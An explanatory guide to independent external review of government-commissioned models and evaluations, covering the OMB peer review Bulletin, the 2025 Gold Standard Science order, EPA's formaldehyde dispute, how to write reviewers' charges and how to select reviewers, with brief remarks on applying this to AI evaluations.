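# Independent external review of government-commissioned models and evaluations, and its use for AI evaluations

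## What external review of government work is and which rules require it

External review is the critical examination of a draft by qualified people who did not produce it and do not work for the body that did. Governments use it to check the models and evaluations behind large decisions, such as the population projections used to restrict fishing or the risk assessments used to set limits on a chemical in drinking water. US officials usually call it peer review, and since 2005 a government-wide rule has required it for the more important scientific documents that federal agencies publish.

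Without external review, the only people who have checked the work are the people who did it. They chose the assumptions, so they are badly placed to notice a poor one, and readers can't tell from a finished number which guesses went into it. The people affected rarely have the data or training to check for themselves. President Trump's executive order of May 2025, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, gives an example of how much can depend on one modelling choice (Federal Register, 2025). The National Marine Fisheries Service had based an official opinion on a projection of the North Atlantic right whale population that it admitted was a worst case and believed was "very likely" wrong. The order says that the measures the agency proposed could have destroyed the Maine lobster fishery, and that a federal appeals court later overturned the opinion because looking for a worst case had skewed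 how the agency treated the evidence. The order is a political document, and its choice of examples reflects that. Outside reviewers might not have changed this projection, but review is an earlier and less expensive way to challenge a modelling assumption than a lawsuit.

### What reviewers do, and how it differs from other checks

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agencies' spending and regulations, wrote the American rule. Its description of the reviewer's job, in the Federal Register of January 2005, would apply in any country. Reviewers assess whether the hypotheses are clear, the research design is valid, the methods are sound and suit the question, and the conclusions follow from the analysis. They write a critique, which the producer uses to improve the draft. Accountable officials, not reviewers, decide whether to publish and use the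 work. OMB also reserves policy questions for the government, such as how much uncertainty is acceptable or how much precaution to build in.

Journal peer review is the practice most similar to external review of government work. Journal reviewers help an editor decide whether an article merits publication, often without access to the data or model behind it, and their rigor varies widely between journals. They may not have considered the question the agency needs answered, such as how uncertain a particular finding is. OMB therefore does not accept journal publication alone as sufficient proof that work needs no further review.

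Public comment is meant to be open to anyone with an interest in the outcome, so it cannot replace review. The specialists who know a field best may never file a comment, and nothing guarantees that a qualified and impartial person has read the draft closely.

Replication means doing the work again. A reviewer may rerun a few calculations but mostly reads and judges, whereas a replicator comes back with a new result to set beside the old one. (The vocabulary is unsettled. NIH's *Leading in Gold Standard Science* (2025), a plan from the US medical research agency, uses "replicability" for repeating a study with the same methods and "reproducibility" for testing its hypothesis by several methods. Many researchers use "reproducibility" for rerunning the original data and code.)

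An auditor compares conduct with a standard. In 2001, for example, Congress's audit office examined how the Environmental Protection Agency screened the outside scientists on its Science Advisory Board, and found that staff did not routinely ensure that panel members' financial disclosures were complete. The finding was about the screening procedure, not whether the board's science was right. An evaluation can pass an audit and still be wrong if the producer followed a bad plan.

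### The parties, and why independence has two sides

Four parties have a stake in a review. The commissioning agency orders the model or evaluation and will use or publish it. The producer builds the model or carries out the evaluation, and may be the agency's own staff, a contractor or a research group. The reviewers criticise the draft. The fourth party is the people whom the result affects, such as firms, workers, patients or taxpayers. Being affected does not entitle them to be reviewers, and they give their views mainly through public comment.

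A reviewer of a contractor's work has to be independent of both the contractor and the agency that commissioned it. Suppose that an agency hires a firm to forecast traffic over a planned bridge and tells it to use the agency's own figure for population growth. An engineer who helped write the firm's software has a reason to go easy on the code. A consultant who has never met the firm but depends on contracts from the same agency can criticize the code freely, but has a reason not to question the growth figure. Ties to the contractor make a reviewer less likely to report errors in execution, and ties to the agency have the same effect on errors in the question, the supplied data and the prescribed assumptions. The same worry arises when no contractor is involved. The Congressional Research Service's *Peer Review*, a history of the American rule updated in February 2005, recounts that OMB thought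 independent review especially important for regulation because agencies often develop or fund the science behind their rules and then oversee the review of it.

A reviewer can be independent of an agency even if she has received money from it. OMB generally sees no threat to independence in a research grant that a scientist won in open competition with her own proposal, but a consulting contract with the office that sponsors the review may well be a threat.

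An AI evaluation is a test or study of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards prevent it from doing. A government body might run one to learn whether a chatbot gives usable help with a cyberattack. Such work also involves the developer, the company that built the system. The developer usually controls access to the system and has a commercial interest in the result.

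### The OMB Bulletin

The American rule is OMB's Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review (the OMB Bulletin). Its legal basis is the Information Quality Act of 2000, in which Congress told OMB to issue guidelines on the quality of the information that agencies give the public. The Act did not mention peer review. Some agencies already had peer review policies (the Environmental Protection Agency adopted one in 1993) but did not always follow them, and others had none.

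OMB published a first proposal in September 2003 and received 187 comments. Many people disliked it, and according to the Congressional Research Service, some feared it would create a centralised review system inside OMB that politicians or regulated companies could manipulate, while critics of such systems had long suspected that their main purpose was to delay regulation. The draft would also have barred reviewers who held research grants from the agency concerned, which in some fields would have excluded many of the experts. OMB encouraged a public workshop at the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the federal government on science, and issued a revised draft in April 2004. The revision gave agencies far more room to decide what needed review and dropped the ban on grant holders. It drew 57 comments, some from people who thought OMB had now weakened the rule too much. The final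 text, issued in December 2004 and published in January 2005, also required agencies to disclose reviewers' names and report to OMB each year.

The Bulletin has two tiers. The lower tier covers "influential scientific information", which an agency can reasonably expect to have a clear and substantial impact on important public policies or private decisions. The upper tier covers highly influential scientific assessments. An assessment evaluates a body of knowledge, typically by combining several sources of data, models and assumptions and using professional judgment to fill the gaps.

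| | Influential scientific information | Highly influential scientific assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What qualifies | Clear and substantial impact on important policies or private decisions | Possible impact above $500 million in any one year; or novel, controversial, precedent-setting or of significant interagency interest |
| The agency's own scientists as reviewers | Permitted if they had no part in the draft | Barred |
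| Using the same reviewer again | Rotation encouraged on standing panels | Only if the person is essential |
| Background on key studies and models | No specific duty | Agency must supply it |
| Public comment during the review | Agency's choice | Whenever feasible and appropriate |
| Response document, the agency's published reply | Optional | Mandatory, with reasons |

A document belongs in the upper tier if it meets the $500 million threshold or if it is novel or controversial, even if it has no measurable economic effect. OMB included the qualitative test partly for cases where nobody can predict the economic effect. The agency decides which documents qualify, or the head of OMB's regulatory office can decide for it. A lower-tier review need not be external in the sense used here, since colleagues at the same agency may conduct it.

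Both tiers require the agency to publish the reviewers' names, their comments (word for word or in summary) and the charge, which is the reviewers' written instructions on what to examine. An agency can meet either tier's requirements by relying on a National Academy of Sciences report, commissioning the Academy to do the review, or using another procedure that OMB has approved.

The Bulletin has broad exemptions. Agencies need not seek review of information on national security, foreign affairs or trade negotiations where review would interfere with secrecy or speed. They also need not seek review of urgent health and safety findings, accounting, budget, actuarial and financial information, or routine official statistics. Individual permits and licences are mostly exempt. The cost-benefit documents that accompany regulations are exempt because other parts of government already review them,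 but the underlying data and models are still covered. An agency head can waive or postpone a review for a compelling reason, and the Bulletin creates no right enforceable in court.

The Bulletin is also limited to information that an agency "disseminates", meaning information it publishes as its official position. It covers a contractor's study only once the agency plans to release the study to the public, and it never covers a document that circulates solely inside government, even if the document is important.

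OMB wrote these definitions long before governments tested AI systems, but they seem broad enough to cover some of that work. They include engineering data, technology assessments and hazard determinations, and almost any published government evaluation of a new AI system could count as novel. A single test score is probably not an "assessment", but a report that combines several tests into a judgment about danger probably is. The agency could still easily avoid review by using the national security exemption or by not publishing the evaluation.

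### When the reviewers form a committee

A panel review, in which experts deliberate together, may also come under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. The Act applies when an agency sets up or uses a group that includes people from outside government and wants collective advice from it. The agency must then give the committee a charter, announce its meetings, hold them in public as a rule, and make its minutes and papers available, with exceptions for material such as classified information and trade secrets. The membership must be fairly balanced in the points of view represented and the functions to be performed. This requirement is potentially wider than the one in the OMB Bulletin, which defines balance as a spread of respected scientific views and expressly excludes balancing stakeholders or political interests. A letter review, in which each expert sends in a separate opinion,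 generally falls outside the Act, which makes it attractive to an agency short of time.

### The rules since 2025

The executive order with the right whale example, signed on 23 May 2025, defines "Gold Standard Science" by nine criteria, including that science be "subject to unbiased peer review" and free of conflicts of interest. The order does not define unbiased peer review or set out a procedure for it, including what the charge to reviewers should cover, how they are chosen or whether their comments are published. It mostly gives reviewers more material to work with. Agencies must publish the data and models behind influential scientific information, including source code, as far as practicable. They must also document how uncertainty carries through a model, and hold contractors to the same rules where they can. Each agency head decides whether the order applies to military, foreign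 and security matters.

The White House science office followed with guidance on 23 June. Agencies had to send it implementation plans by 22 August 2025 and a report every September thereafter, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of biology societies. Daniel (2025), in *‘Gold Standard Science’ Plans Emphasize Existing Agency Efforts*, found that the plans largely committed agencies to continuing or expanding policies they already had. The second round looks similar, at least for external review. HHS (2026), the federal health department, lists new steps under the heading of unbiased peer review, but they concern the review of grant applications. It reports that it follows the OMB Bulletin for the review of its own publications.

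Supporters see the order as overdue. In *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, the institute's Marlo Lewis called it a "sea-change." The order also instructs agencies to protect employees who hold dissenting scientific opinions. Most critics object to who applies the nine criteria rather than to the criteria themselves. Each agency must put a senior political appointee in charge of alleged violations, and PEER, an advocacy group for public employees, complains that these appointees need no scientific expertise and that their decisions cannot be appealed. The order's text supports this complaint, since the appointee "may" consult scientists when setting up the process, and that process is the only one available unless another law provides otherwise. Michael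 Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, answers that in a democracy the people's appointees ought to direct publicly funded research.

Whether the administration has applied the standard selectively is a separate question that depends on individual cases. In the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration promised 'gold standard science.' Scientists say they got fool's gold* (2026), a former senior official of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention points to changes in the committee that advises on vaccines. The White House spokesman replied that critics who kept silent during the pandemic were "either delusional or partisan hacks". Maryam Zaringhalam, a science official under President Biden, told Daniel that the Energy Department's 2025 climate report had not gone through regular peer review. Lupia, Goodman and colleagues (2025) had asked agencies in *A Response to OSTP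 Agency Guidance for Implementing Gold Standard Science* to guard against this sort of dispute by holding criticisms of a scientific claim to the same standard as the claim.

The OMB Bulletin appears unchanged since OMB published it in 2005. The health department's September 2026 report links to the original text, and no revision has come to light. The *Information Quality Assurance Act of 2025*, which the House of Representatives passed in February 2026, could still lead to a revision indirectly. It would require OMB to update its general guidelines on information quality, though it contains nothing on peer review. R&D World's *White House proposes giving political appointees final say on grants* describes an OMB proposal from spring 2026 that would make peer review of research grants advisory and give political appointees the final say. The proposal would not change the review of agencies'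 own documents.

The European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board examines the Commission's draft impact assessments. This is not strictly external review, because the board is part of the Commission and its members work there full time, including those recruited from outside. Britain's nearest equivalent is the Aqua Book, the government's guidance on assuring the quality of its analysis.

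## Planning the review and writing the charge

An official planning a review has to decide whether earlier review is enough, how thorough a new one should be, whether reviewers write letters or sit as a panel, whether they see the model before or after it runs, and who manages them. OMB leaves most of these decisions to the agency. In its Federal Register notes on the Bulletin, OMB mainly explains what agencies should weigh. It treats delay as a real drawback, since government and private decisions may have to wait for the reviewers.

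### Whether an earlier review is enough

An agency can skip a new review if the work has already had an adequate one. OMB asks the agency to consider how novel and complex the science is, how much the decision depends on it, how much review it has had, and whether more would be worth the cost. This judgment is fairly easy if the document hasn't changed since its review, but harder if the agency has revised it.

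The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faced this question with formaldehyde, a gas used in glues, plastics and wood products. Breathing it irritates the eyes and nose, and high long-term exposure can cause cancer. In December 2024 EPA finished a risk evaluation that took its values for long-term exposure from another EPA programme, the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), whose cancer estimate assumes that any additional exposure adds some risk. In December 2025 EPA proposed to drop those values and assume a threshold instead. On this view, formaldehyde causes cancer only at concentrations well above those that irritate, so a limit that prevents irritation also prevents cancer, and EPA doesn't need a separate cancer calculation.

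The draft also changes the calculation for irritation. EPA takes a concentration at which volunteers showed little or no effect and divides it by a factor that allows for more sensitive people. In 2024 it divided 0.5 parts per million by 3, which gives about 0.17. The new draft starts from a lower concentration, 0.3, but divides it by 1, which removes the allowance for sensitive people and gives a result of 0.3, 80% higher than before. EPA still concludes that formaldehyde poses an unreasonable risk, but for five uses the air workers breathe no longer contributes to that conclusion.

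EPA (2025) announced that "additional peer review is not necessary", saying that its draft carries out the recommendations of several review bodies. *Formaldehyde; Updated Draft Risk Calculation Memorandum* (2025), the notice that gives EPA's reasoning, relies mostly on two standing committees. The Science Advisory Committee on Chemicals reported in August 2024 that the IRIS cancer value should not be used, that most of the information it had heard favoured a threshold, and that EPA "could consider" irritation as an effect whose prevention would also protect against all the later ones. The Human Studies Review Board said that a starting point for irritation needed no extra factor for sensitive people, and the chemicals committee suggested a factor of 1 or 3. According to the notice, EPA's leadership in 2024 had told staff to keep the IRIS values despite the criticism.

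California's health hazard office gives the fullest reply. OEHHA (2026) argues that EPA is treating the views of some members of the chemicals committee as the verdict of the whole. The committee did not agree on how formaldehyde causes cancer or on the right factor for sensitive people, whereas the IRIS assessment had gone through a seven-step process that included a consensus review by the National Academies. The office also disputes the evidence for dropping the sensitivity factor. About half the volunteers in one key study counted as "hypersensitive", but the researchers had tested their sensitivity with carbon dioxide, not formaldehyde. The World Health Organization, which EPA quotes in support, applied a factor of 5 to two of the same studies. The office wants independent external review before EPA departs from its own cancer guidelines.

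Other critics question EPA's motives or consistency. UCSF PRHE's *EPA's proposed changes to its formaldehyde risk evaluation echo chemical industry demands* (2025) matches five of the changes to positions the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, took in May 2024. The overlap is a reason to look at the draft closely, but it doesn't show that the changes are wrong. Gehrke and Pacenza (2026), in *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising "Gold Standard" Suppression*, call it hypocritical to cite the peer review record to justify a new calculation and then exempt that calculation from peer review.

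EPA's case is reasonable on the threshold question but weak on the figure of 0.3 parts per million. The committee did examine the threshold question. It was divided, but the passage California quotes to show this describes the members who sided with the 2024 evaluation as a minority. On the figure, the committee asked EPA to check whether 0.5, or something lower or higher, was right, and EPA's notice cites no reviewer who recommended 0.3. EPA says in the notice that the volunteer studies reported no effects at a constant 0.3, but the notice's table shows that people in one of the four studies reported discomfort at 0.24 during the last three hours of exposure. EPA may have a good explanation, but a reviewer of the new draft would have asked for it.

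A planner can avoid this kind of dispute by listing every element of the revised work that affects the result, with the page where the earlier reviewers examined it. Any element without a page reference still needs review. For formaldehyde, the list of unreviewed elements would have been short, and two or three experts could have reviewed them by letter during EPA's 60-day public comment period, probably without adding delay. EPA's web page on formaldehyde still described the memorandum as a draft in September 2026.

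### How thorough the review should be

OMB wants more rigorous review for work that uses novel methods, sets a precedent, is hard to interpret or is likely to change a policy with large effects. It suggests comparing the costs and benefits of review, but acknowledges that agencies will often struggle to quantify either.

Britain has a similar principle, which it adopted after an embarrassing failure. In October 2012 the Department for Transport cancelled its competition to run trains on the West Coast main line, because it had found mistakes in how its staff calculated the financial guarantees that bidders had to provide. Sir Nicholas Macpherson, then the Treasury's most senior civil servant, reviewed the quality of modelling across government. A working group that followed his review compiled guidance for all departments, which came out as HM Treasury's *The Aqua Book* (2015). The current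 edition is the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), published in July 2025. (The name stands for "analytical quality assurance".)

The amount of checking should match the risk. *Proportionality*, Best Practice and Impact's pre-publication draft of the new edition's chapter on this, bases the amount on the analysis's potential effect, size and complexity, and tells departments to assess the business risks in a structured way. It also requires the checker to be independent of the person who did the work, with more separation for more important, larger or more complex work. The draft had no official status, so the final wording may differ. A small internal estimate might need checking only by a colleague from another team, while a model used to decide who runs a railway probably needs outside reviewers.

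Risk depends on what the analysis is for. The same spreadsheet could need an hour of checking if it supports a briefing but several weeks if it sets the terms of a contract. The analyst may not know the purpose, so the guidance makes the commissioner responsible for ensuring that analysts understand the context of the question, as Beeley explains in *Guidance on producing quality analysis for government*, a set of notes on the first edition.

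The American OMB Bulletin would probably not have covered the rail model, because calculations of bidders' guarantees are financial and usually stay inside government. The British Aqua Book does cover it, since it applies to both published and unpublished analysis, but it lets the department decide how far outside to look for a reviewer. An agency planning a review of unpublished work would benefit from using the British test to decide how much review to have and the American rules to carry it out.

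### Letters or a panel

Letter reviews are generally faster than panels. OMB considers them more suitable when a draft covers a single discipline, or when showing a sensitive draft to a public panel could harm government or private interests. If there is enough time and money, OMB prefers panels because the reviewers can learn from one another. For example, an economist on a panel may learn from an epidemiologist that a trend she took for granted is in dispute, which she might not find out if they reviewed the draft separately.

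EPA's formaldehyde review gives some idea of how long a panel takes. According to the *Risk Evaluation for Formaldehyde*, EPA released its draft on 15 March 2024, and the chemicals committee met from 20 to 23 May. The committee's report came out on 2 August, 20 weeks after the draft, and EPA took about four more months to finish the evaluation. That committee already existed, whereas a new panel would also need time to recruit members and, if the Federal Advisory Committee Act applies, to get a charter.

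Another drawback of panels, also seen in the formaldehyde dispute, is that a joint report tends to describe disagreement in phrases like "many members" or "a minority", which each side can later quote as it likes. When reviewers write separate letters, readers can count how many held each view. The planner should ask a divided panel to state those numbers and explain the reasons for each view.

An agency can also combine letter reviews with a panel. In the most thorough process OMB describes, a few experts first send confidential letters, the agency then releases the draft for public comment, and a panel reviews it formally. This is slow and expensive, and OMB recommends it for complex work across several disciplines, especially if the work is novel or sets a precedent. For a long report, an agency can save time by giving different chapters to different reviewers, but someone then has to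 check that the chapters fit together.

### Before or after the model runs

Most reviewers see a finished draft, but OMB thinks consulting them earlier is generally most useful. In a risk assessment, for instance, experts can examine the choice of data and the model's design before the agency spends money on running it. If they find the data inadequate, the agency still has time to collect better data. Once the results are in, the same criticism may require months of rework, and the producer has a strong reason to argue that the flaw doesn't matter.

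Early review can't replace late review, because reviewers can't check code that hasn't been written or judge whether conclusions follow from results that don't exist yet. For an important model, a sensible compromise is a short letter review of the design, followed by a full review of the draft. The letter review adds several weeks at the start but may save more time later. It also leaves a record of what the agency planned before it knew the answer, which makes it harder to change the method quietly if the answer is unwelcome. Anyone who reviews both stages will be judging a design they helped to shape, so at least some of the later reviewers should be new.

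If the work supports a regulation, the review should come before the agency announces its options. OMB warns that after the announcement, the agency has committed to an approach and interest groups have settled into their positions. An agency that can't move a legal deadline should postpone part of the review rather than cancel it, and complete that part as soon as practicable. OMB doesn't normally accept a deadline from a court settlement as an excuse, since the agency could have negotiated for enough time.

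### Who manages the review

The manager recruits the reviewers, sends them the material and collects their comments. OMB permits an agency to hand over this work but doesn't require it to.

| Manager | For | Against | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency | Staff know the subject and the draft | The office that commissioned the work picks its critics | Shortest, as there is nothing to set up |
| A contractor, professional society or non-profit body | Someone outside the agency can choose the reviewers | The agency still writes the contract and pays | Adds the time needed to agree a contract |
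| A standing committee | Members, staff and rules are already in place | Members may grow close to the agency or lack the right specialists | About 20 weeks for formaldehyde |
| The National Academies | High standing; OMB presumes their main findings adequate | Expensive, and the agency gives up much of its control | Usually longest; they reviewed an April 2022 formaldehyde draft in 2023 |

For an ordinary model, a contractor is often the best choice, as long as the contract actually lets the contractor choose the reviewers. Some agencies have a permanent arrangement like this. For example, the Center for Independent Experts supplies reviewers to the US fisheries service. The National Academies are a better choice when the science is bitterly disputed and the decision can wait a year or more. With OMB's approval, an agency can also have another respected body, such as the Health Effects Institute,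 do the whole assessment.

Using several review managers at once can cause trouble. EPA consulted the National Academies, the Human Studies Review Board and the chemicals committee about overlapping parts of the formaldehyde evidence, but asked them different questions. In July 2023 the review board recommended that EPA coordinate its reviews better. By 2025 each side in the dispute could point to the body it preferred. When more than one group must review the work, a single official should decide who answers which question and what happens if they disagree.

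### The public peer review plan

An American agency must post its plans on its website, in an agenda of forthcoming influential documents that it updates at least every six months. For each document the plan must state:

1. the title, subject and purpose, with someone at the agency to contact
2. whether the agency expects it to be influential scientific information or a highly influential scientific assessment
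3. when the review will take place, including any postponement
4. whether the reviewers will form a panel, write letters or follow an alternative procedure
5. whether the public can comment on the draft and, if so, how and when
6. whether reviewers will receive the significant public comments before they start
7. roughly how many reviewers there will be (three or fewer, four to ten, or more than ten)
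8. the main disciplines or kinds of expertise that the review needs
9. whether the agency or an outside organisation will choose the reviewers
10. whether the agency will invite the public, including scientific societies, to nominate reviewers

The agency must also let the public comment on the plan and must consider the comments. This is the easiest time to object that a model with a large economic component has no economist on the list, or that the agency has put the document in the wrong tier. The main thing missing from the plan is the charge, which the agency has to publish only with the finished review, when it is too late to change the questions. An agency can post a draft charge with the plan, and should do so when the model is controversial.

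### Writing the charge

OMB says the agency should settle the charge before it selects the reviewers. The charge questions determine what expertise the review needs, and an agency that already knows its reviewers can tailor the questions to them, even unintentionally. This order isn't fully possible with a standing committee, because most of the members are already appointed. EPA dealt with this by holding a public meeting on 7 May 2024, two weeks before the formaldehyde review, where committee members and the public could ask about the scope and clarity of the draft questions.

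A good charge includes specific technical questions and a general request to judge the work as a whole. The specific questions direct experts to the parts where the agency most needs help, and the general request lets them raise problems the agency didn't think of. The agency should ask whether the draft identifies its uncertainties and shows how they affect the conclusions, and it can ask what further research would reduce them most. OMB also wants reviewers to separate scientific facts from professional judgments and, where appropriate, to say whether the judgments are reasonable. The charge should also tell reviewers to leave policy to the agency.

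An invented example shows how to apply this. A health department hires a contractor to forecast how many hospital beds a country will need in ten years. The country now has 100,000 beds, which is just enough. The model multiplies daily admissions by the average length of stay, then divides by the share of beds that hospitals aim to keep occupied. The contractor expects admissions to grow by 2% a year. The department has told it to assume that the average stay will get 2% shorter each year, as it has in the recent past. The two trends almost cancel out, so the model forecasts a need for 99,600 beds. The department drafts this charge:

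> The department has adopted the assumption that hospital stays will continue to shorten by 2% a year. Please confirm that (a) the method for forecasting admissions is sound, (b) the code correctly calculates the number of beds, and (c) the forecast is a prudent basis for building no new hospitals. Please limit your comments to these points.

A better version would replace "please confirm" with open questions and remove the limit on comments. In the example below, the reason for each change follows the question.

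1. *Is the method for forecasting admissions suitable for looking ten years ahead? How well would it have predicted the past ten years?* "Sound" has no clear meaning until the reviewer knows what the forecast is for. The second question gives her something to test.
2. *The department told the contractor to assume that stays will shorten by 2% a year. Does the evidence support this figure, and what range do you consider plausible?* The original charge put this assumption out of bounds, although the result depends on it heavily. If stays stopped getting shorter, the same model would forecast a need for 121,900 beds. The new wording also tells readers who chose the figure.
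3. *Does the code do what the documentation describes? Please run the main forecast yourself and report anything that you could not reproduce.* The old question allowed a reviewer to answer after reading the code without running it.
4. *Does the report identify the main uncertainties and show how far each one changes the forecast? Which would further research reduce most?* The original didn't mention uncertainty at all. A planner needs to know whether 99,600 might turn out to be 95,000 or 120,000.
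5. *Where does the report rely on professional judgment, and are those judgments reasonable?* Some of the inputs, such as the future effect of new treatments, can't come from data alone. Readers should know which they are.
6. *Do the conclusions follow from the results? Is there anything else, whether or not we have asked about it, that affects how far the department can rely on this forecast?* This replaces the instruction to limit comments. A reviewer might want to point out, for example, that the model has no winter peak.

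The new charge would end with an instruction that reviewers not recommend how many hospitals to build or what risk of a shortage to accept. This removes the old question about a "prudent basis", in which the department asked forecasting experts to approve a spending decision. The department can still ask reviewers how likely a shortage is under each assumption, because that is a technical question.

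The covering letter should also explain practical matters, including the deadline and whether the published review will attach reviewers' names to their comments. OMB requires agencies to tell reviewers about attribution in advance.

### What reviewers of a model need

For upper-tier reviews, the Bulletin requires agencies to give reviewers enough information to understand the work, including "background information about key studies or models". OMB's explanatory notes mention access to the key studies, data and models, but the rule itself does not, so an agency could argue that a good description is sufficient. For a computer model it isn't, because a description tells reviewers what the producer meant the code to do, and they can't find errors without checking what the code actually does.

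Reviewers of a model should have:

- the code, in the version that produced the results, with instructions for running it
- the input data, or secure access to the data if they include personal or commercial information
- a list of the assumptions, with the source of each and the name of whoever chose it
- sensitivity runs, which show how the result changes when one assumption changes, and a way to request more
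- earlier reviews of the same model and the replies to them
- enough time to use all this

Confidential data make review harder but not impossible. OMB requires reviews to respect confidential business information and intellectual property, and an agency can do this by having reviewers sign a confidentiality agreement or work on the agency's computers. Access to an AI system is harder to arrange because the developer usually controls the system. If reviewers can't see something, the agency should say so when it publishes the review.

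Agencies tend to be least generous with time. The chemicals committee met just over nine weeks after the release of the formaldehyde draft, an evaluation whose final version filled more than a dozen documents. A reviewer who gets two weeks and a 300-page report will read only the summary and the parts closest to her field. For a model of moderate size, several days of paid work spread over six to eight weeks seems a reasonable minimum, with an early call to the producer so that the reviewer doesn't lose a week to trouble installing the software.

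### How a narrow charge can flatter a poor model

Suppose the health department had sent its original charge to able, honest reviewers. They find that the admissions forecast uses a standard method, that the code has no errors, and that there is no reason to build more hospitals if stays keep getting shorter. They answer yes to all three questions, and the department announces that independent experts have confirmed its forecast. Ten years later, stays are no shorter than before, and the country has about 22,000 too few beds. The reviewers made no mistakes, but the department had not asked them whether stays would keep getting shorter.

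The published charge often shows whether reviewers were allowed to question the key assumptions. The most useful check is to find the assumption that changes the result most, usually from the sensitivity runs, and see whether any charge question covers it. If the producer published no sensitivity runs and the charge includes no request for them, that is a bad sign. Phrases such as "has adopted" or "taking as given" mark what reviewers were not supposed to question, and "please confirm" suggests which answer the agency wanted. The reviewers' comments may also include complaints that something important was outside their task, since conscientious reviewers often say so even when told not to.

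A narrow charge can be legitimate if another group has already reviewed the rest of the model, or if an assumption the reviewers must accept is a policy choice, such as the share of hospital beds to keep free for emergencies. The agency should then explain the limit in the charge and repeat it whenever it cites the review. It can fairly say that experts checked the calculation, but not that they endorsed the forecast.

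Well-documented cases of an agency misusing a charge in this way are hard to find. The closest is EPA's argument about the National Academies' review of the IRIS formaldehyde assessment. The chair wrote in the preface that the committee "did not conduct an independent hazard assessment or recommend alternative toxicity values". EPA took this to mean that the committee had not thoroughly reviewed the individual studies, and contrasted the committee with the other two bodies, whose charges did require a critical evaluation of them. EPA's reading goes further than the chair's words, and the committee did look closely at one study, where it couldn't fully replicate EPA's work. OEHHA reads the same review as agreement with EPA's earlier account of how formaldehyde causes cancer. Both readings are possible because the committee's job was to judge how EPA had done the assessment, and even a favourable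 opinion on that doesn't settle whether the resulting cancer value is right.

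## Selecting the reviewers

Once an agency has settled its charge, it can use the questions in it to identify suitable reviewers. The Office of Management and Budget's *Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review* (2005) makes expertise the most important factor in choosing reviewers, and a draft that draws on several disciplines needs reviewers who cover all of them. OMB considers applied mathematics and statistics essential for reviewing a model, because someone has to check the calculations and the claims based on them.

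### Building a pool of candidates

The review manager starts by listing the skills needed to review the draft. The invented hospital-bed forecast calls for five, which follow from its charge: forecasting admissions, understanding what determines how long patients stay, checking code, analysing uncertainty, and judging the effect of new treatments. It's better to list abilities than job titles, because asking for a "professor of health economics" could let in someone who has never run a forecasting model and exclude a hospital statistician who runs one every winter.

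The manager then needs more candidates than there are seats, because some will decline and others will turn out to have conflicts of interest. The manager can ask the public and scientific societies for nominations, which OMB thinks may also strengthen respect for the reviewers' independence. The Energy Department, for example, has used the American Society of Mechanical Engineers to find potential reviewers from a variety of societies. The US Preventive Services Task Force, which recommends screening tests and other preventive care, asks specialist organisations for names while its draft research plan is open for public comment (USPSTF, *Procedure Manual Appendix XV. Specialist Expert Reviewer Nomination and Selection*). Each nomination comes with a CV and a short explanation of how the person meets the criteria. Asking this early gives the task force time to assemble reviewers before it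 has anything for them to review.

Organised groups are more likely to nominate people than unorganised ones, so the manager should treat a nomination as a suggestion and record who made it. A literature search can find people whom nobody has a reason to nominate. The search can start with the draft's own reference list, but that list consists of work the producer found useful, so the search should also cover papers that criticise the method or use a different one.

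Next, the manager removes anyone who worked on the draft, lacks the skills or can't meet the dates. Checking for conflicts of interest takes longer. She can also have someone else check her choices. The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), a private body that certifies fisheries as sustainable, keeps a standing pool of reviewers. MSC's *Peer Review College* describes how two outside experts verify the candidates for each assessment.

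### Choosing a group, not the best individuals

Suppose eight candidates for the hospital review pass this screening and the department can afford three. For each skill, the manager gives a candidate 2 if they could lead that part of the review, 1 if they have only a working knowledge, and 0 otherwise.

| Candidate | Admissions | Length of stay | Code | Uncertainty | New treatments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
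| Adams | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Baker | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Chen | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Diaz | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Evans | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Fox | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Grant | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Hughes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Adams, Baker and Chen have the highest totals, and all three could lead on admissions and uncertainty. None of them could lead on length of stay, the assumption that could leave the country 22,000 beds short if it is wrong. They would probably review the forecasting method well but accept the department's figure of 2% a year for length of stay, because they don't know enough to challenge it.

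Replacing Chen with Diaz closes the gap and lowers the combined total by only one point. A panel of Adams, Evans and Diaz would be even more useful. Evans has the lowest total of the eight, but she and Adams can lead on all five skills between them, so the manager could choose the third reviewer for their views. Diaz thinks that hospital stays can hardly get any shorter, whereas Evans expects new treatments to keep shortening them, and the department would hear both sides of the question that matters most to its forecast. Chen is the natural reserve for Adams because he can lead on the same three skills.

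The manager should write down the evidence for each 2, such as a published model or a job the person has done. A candidate like Hughes is easy to overrate because he can talk sensibly about every part of the forecast, even though he isn't an expert in any of them.

### What balance means

Like Diaz and Evans, OMB wants reviewers who disagree with one another. The Bulletin uses "balance" to mean a spread of respected scientific views, and OMB argues that competing views may produce a sharper review. The National Academy of Sciences goes further and recruits people with strong opinions to test its reports before it releases them.

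The Bulletin's first draft included attempts to balance reviewers' biases, which COGR, an association of research universities, listed among the draft's most contentious issues. The revised draft asked for breadth of scientific perspectives instead. The change makes sense because two reviewers' biases don't necessarily cancel out. One may be wrong about the data and the other about the statistics, which would leave the agency with two errors.

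A balanced panel doesn't need equal numbers of supporters and opponents. If nine in ten specialists accept a method, a panel with one supporter and one opponent misrepresents the field, but a panel of only supporters may miss the method's weak points. Reviewers don't vote on whether the draft is right, so one able dissenter is usually enough to make sure someone raises the objections.

### Whether affected groups belong on the panel

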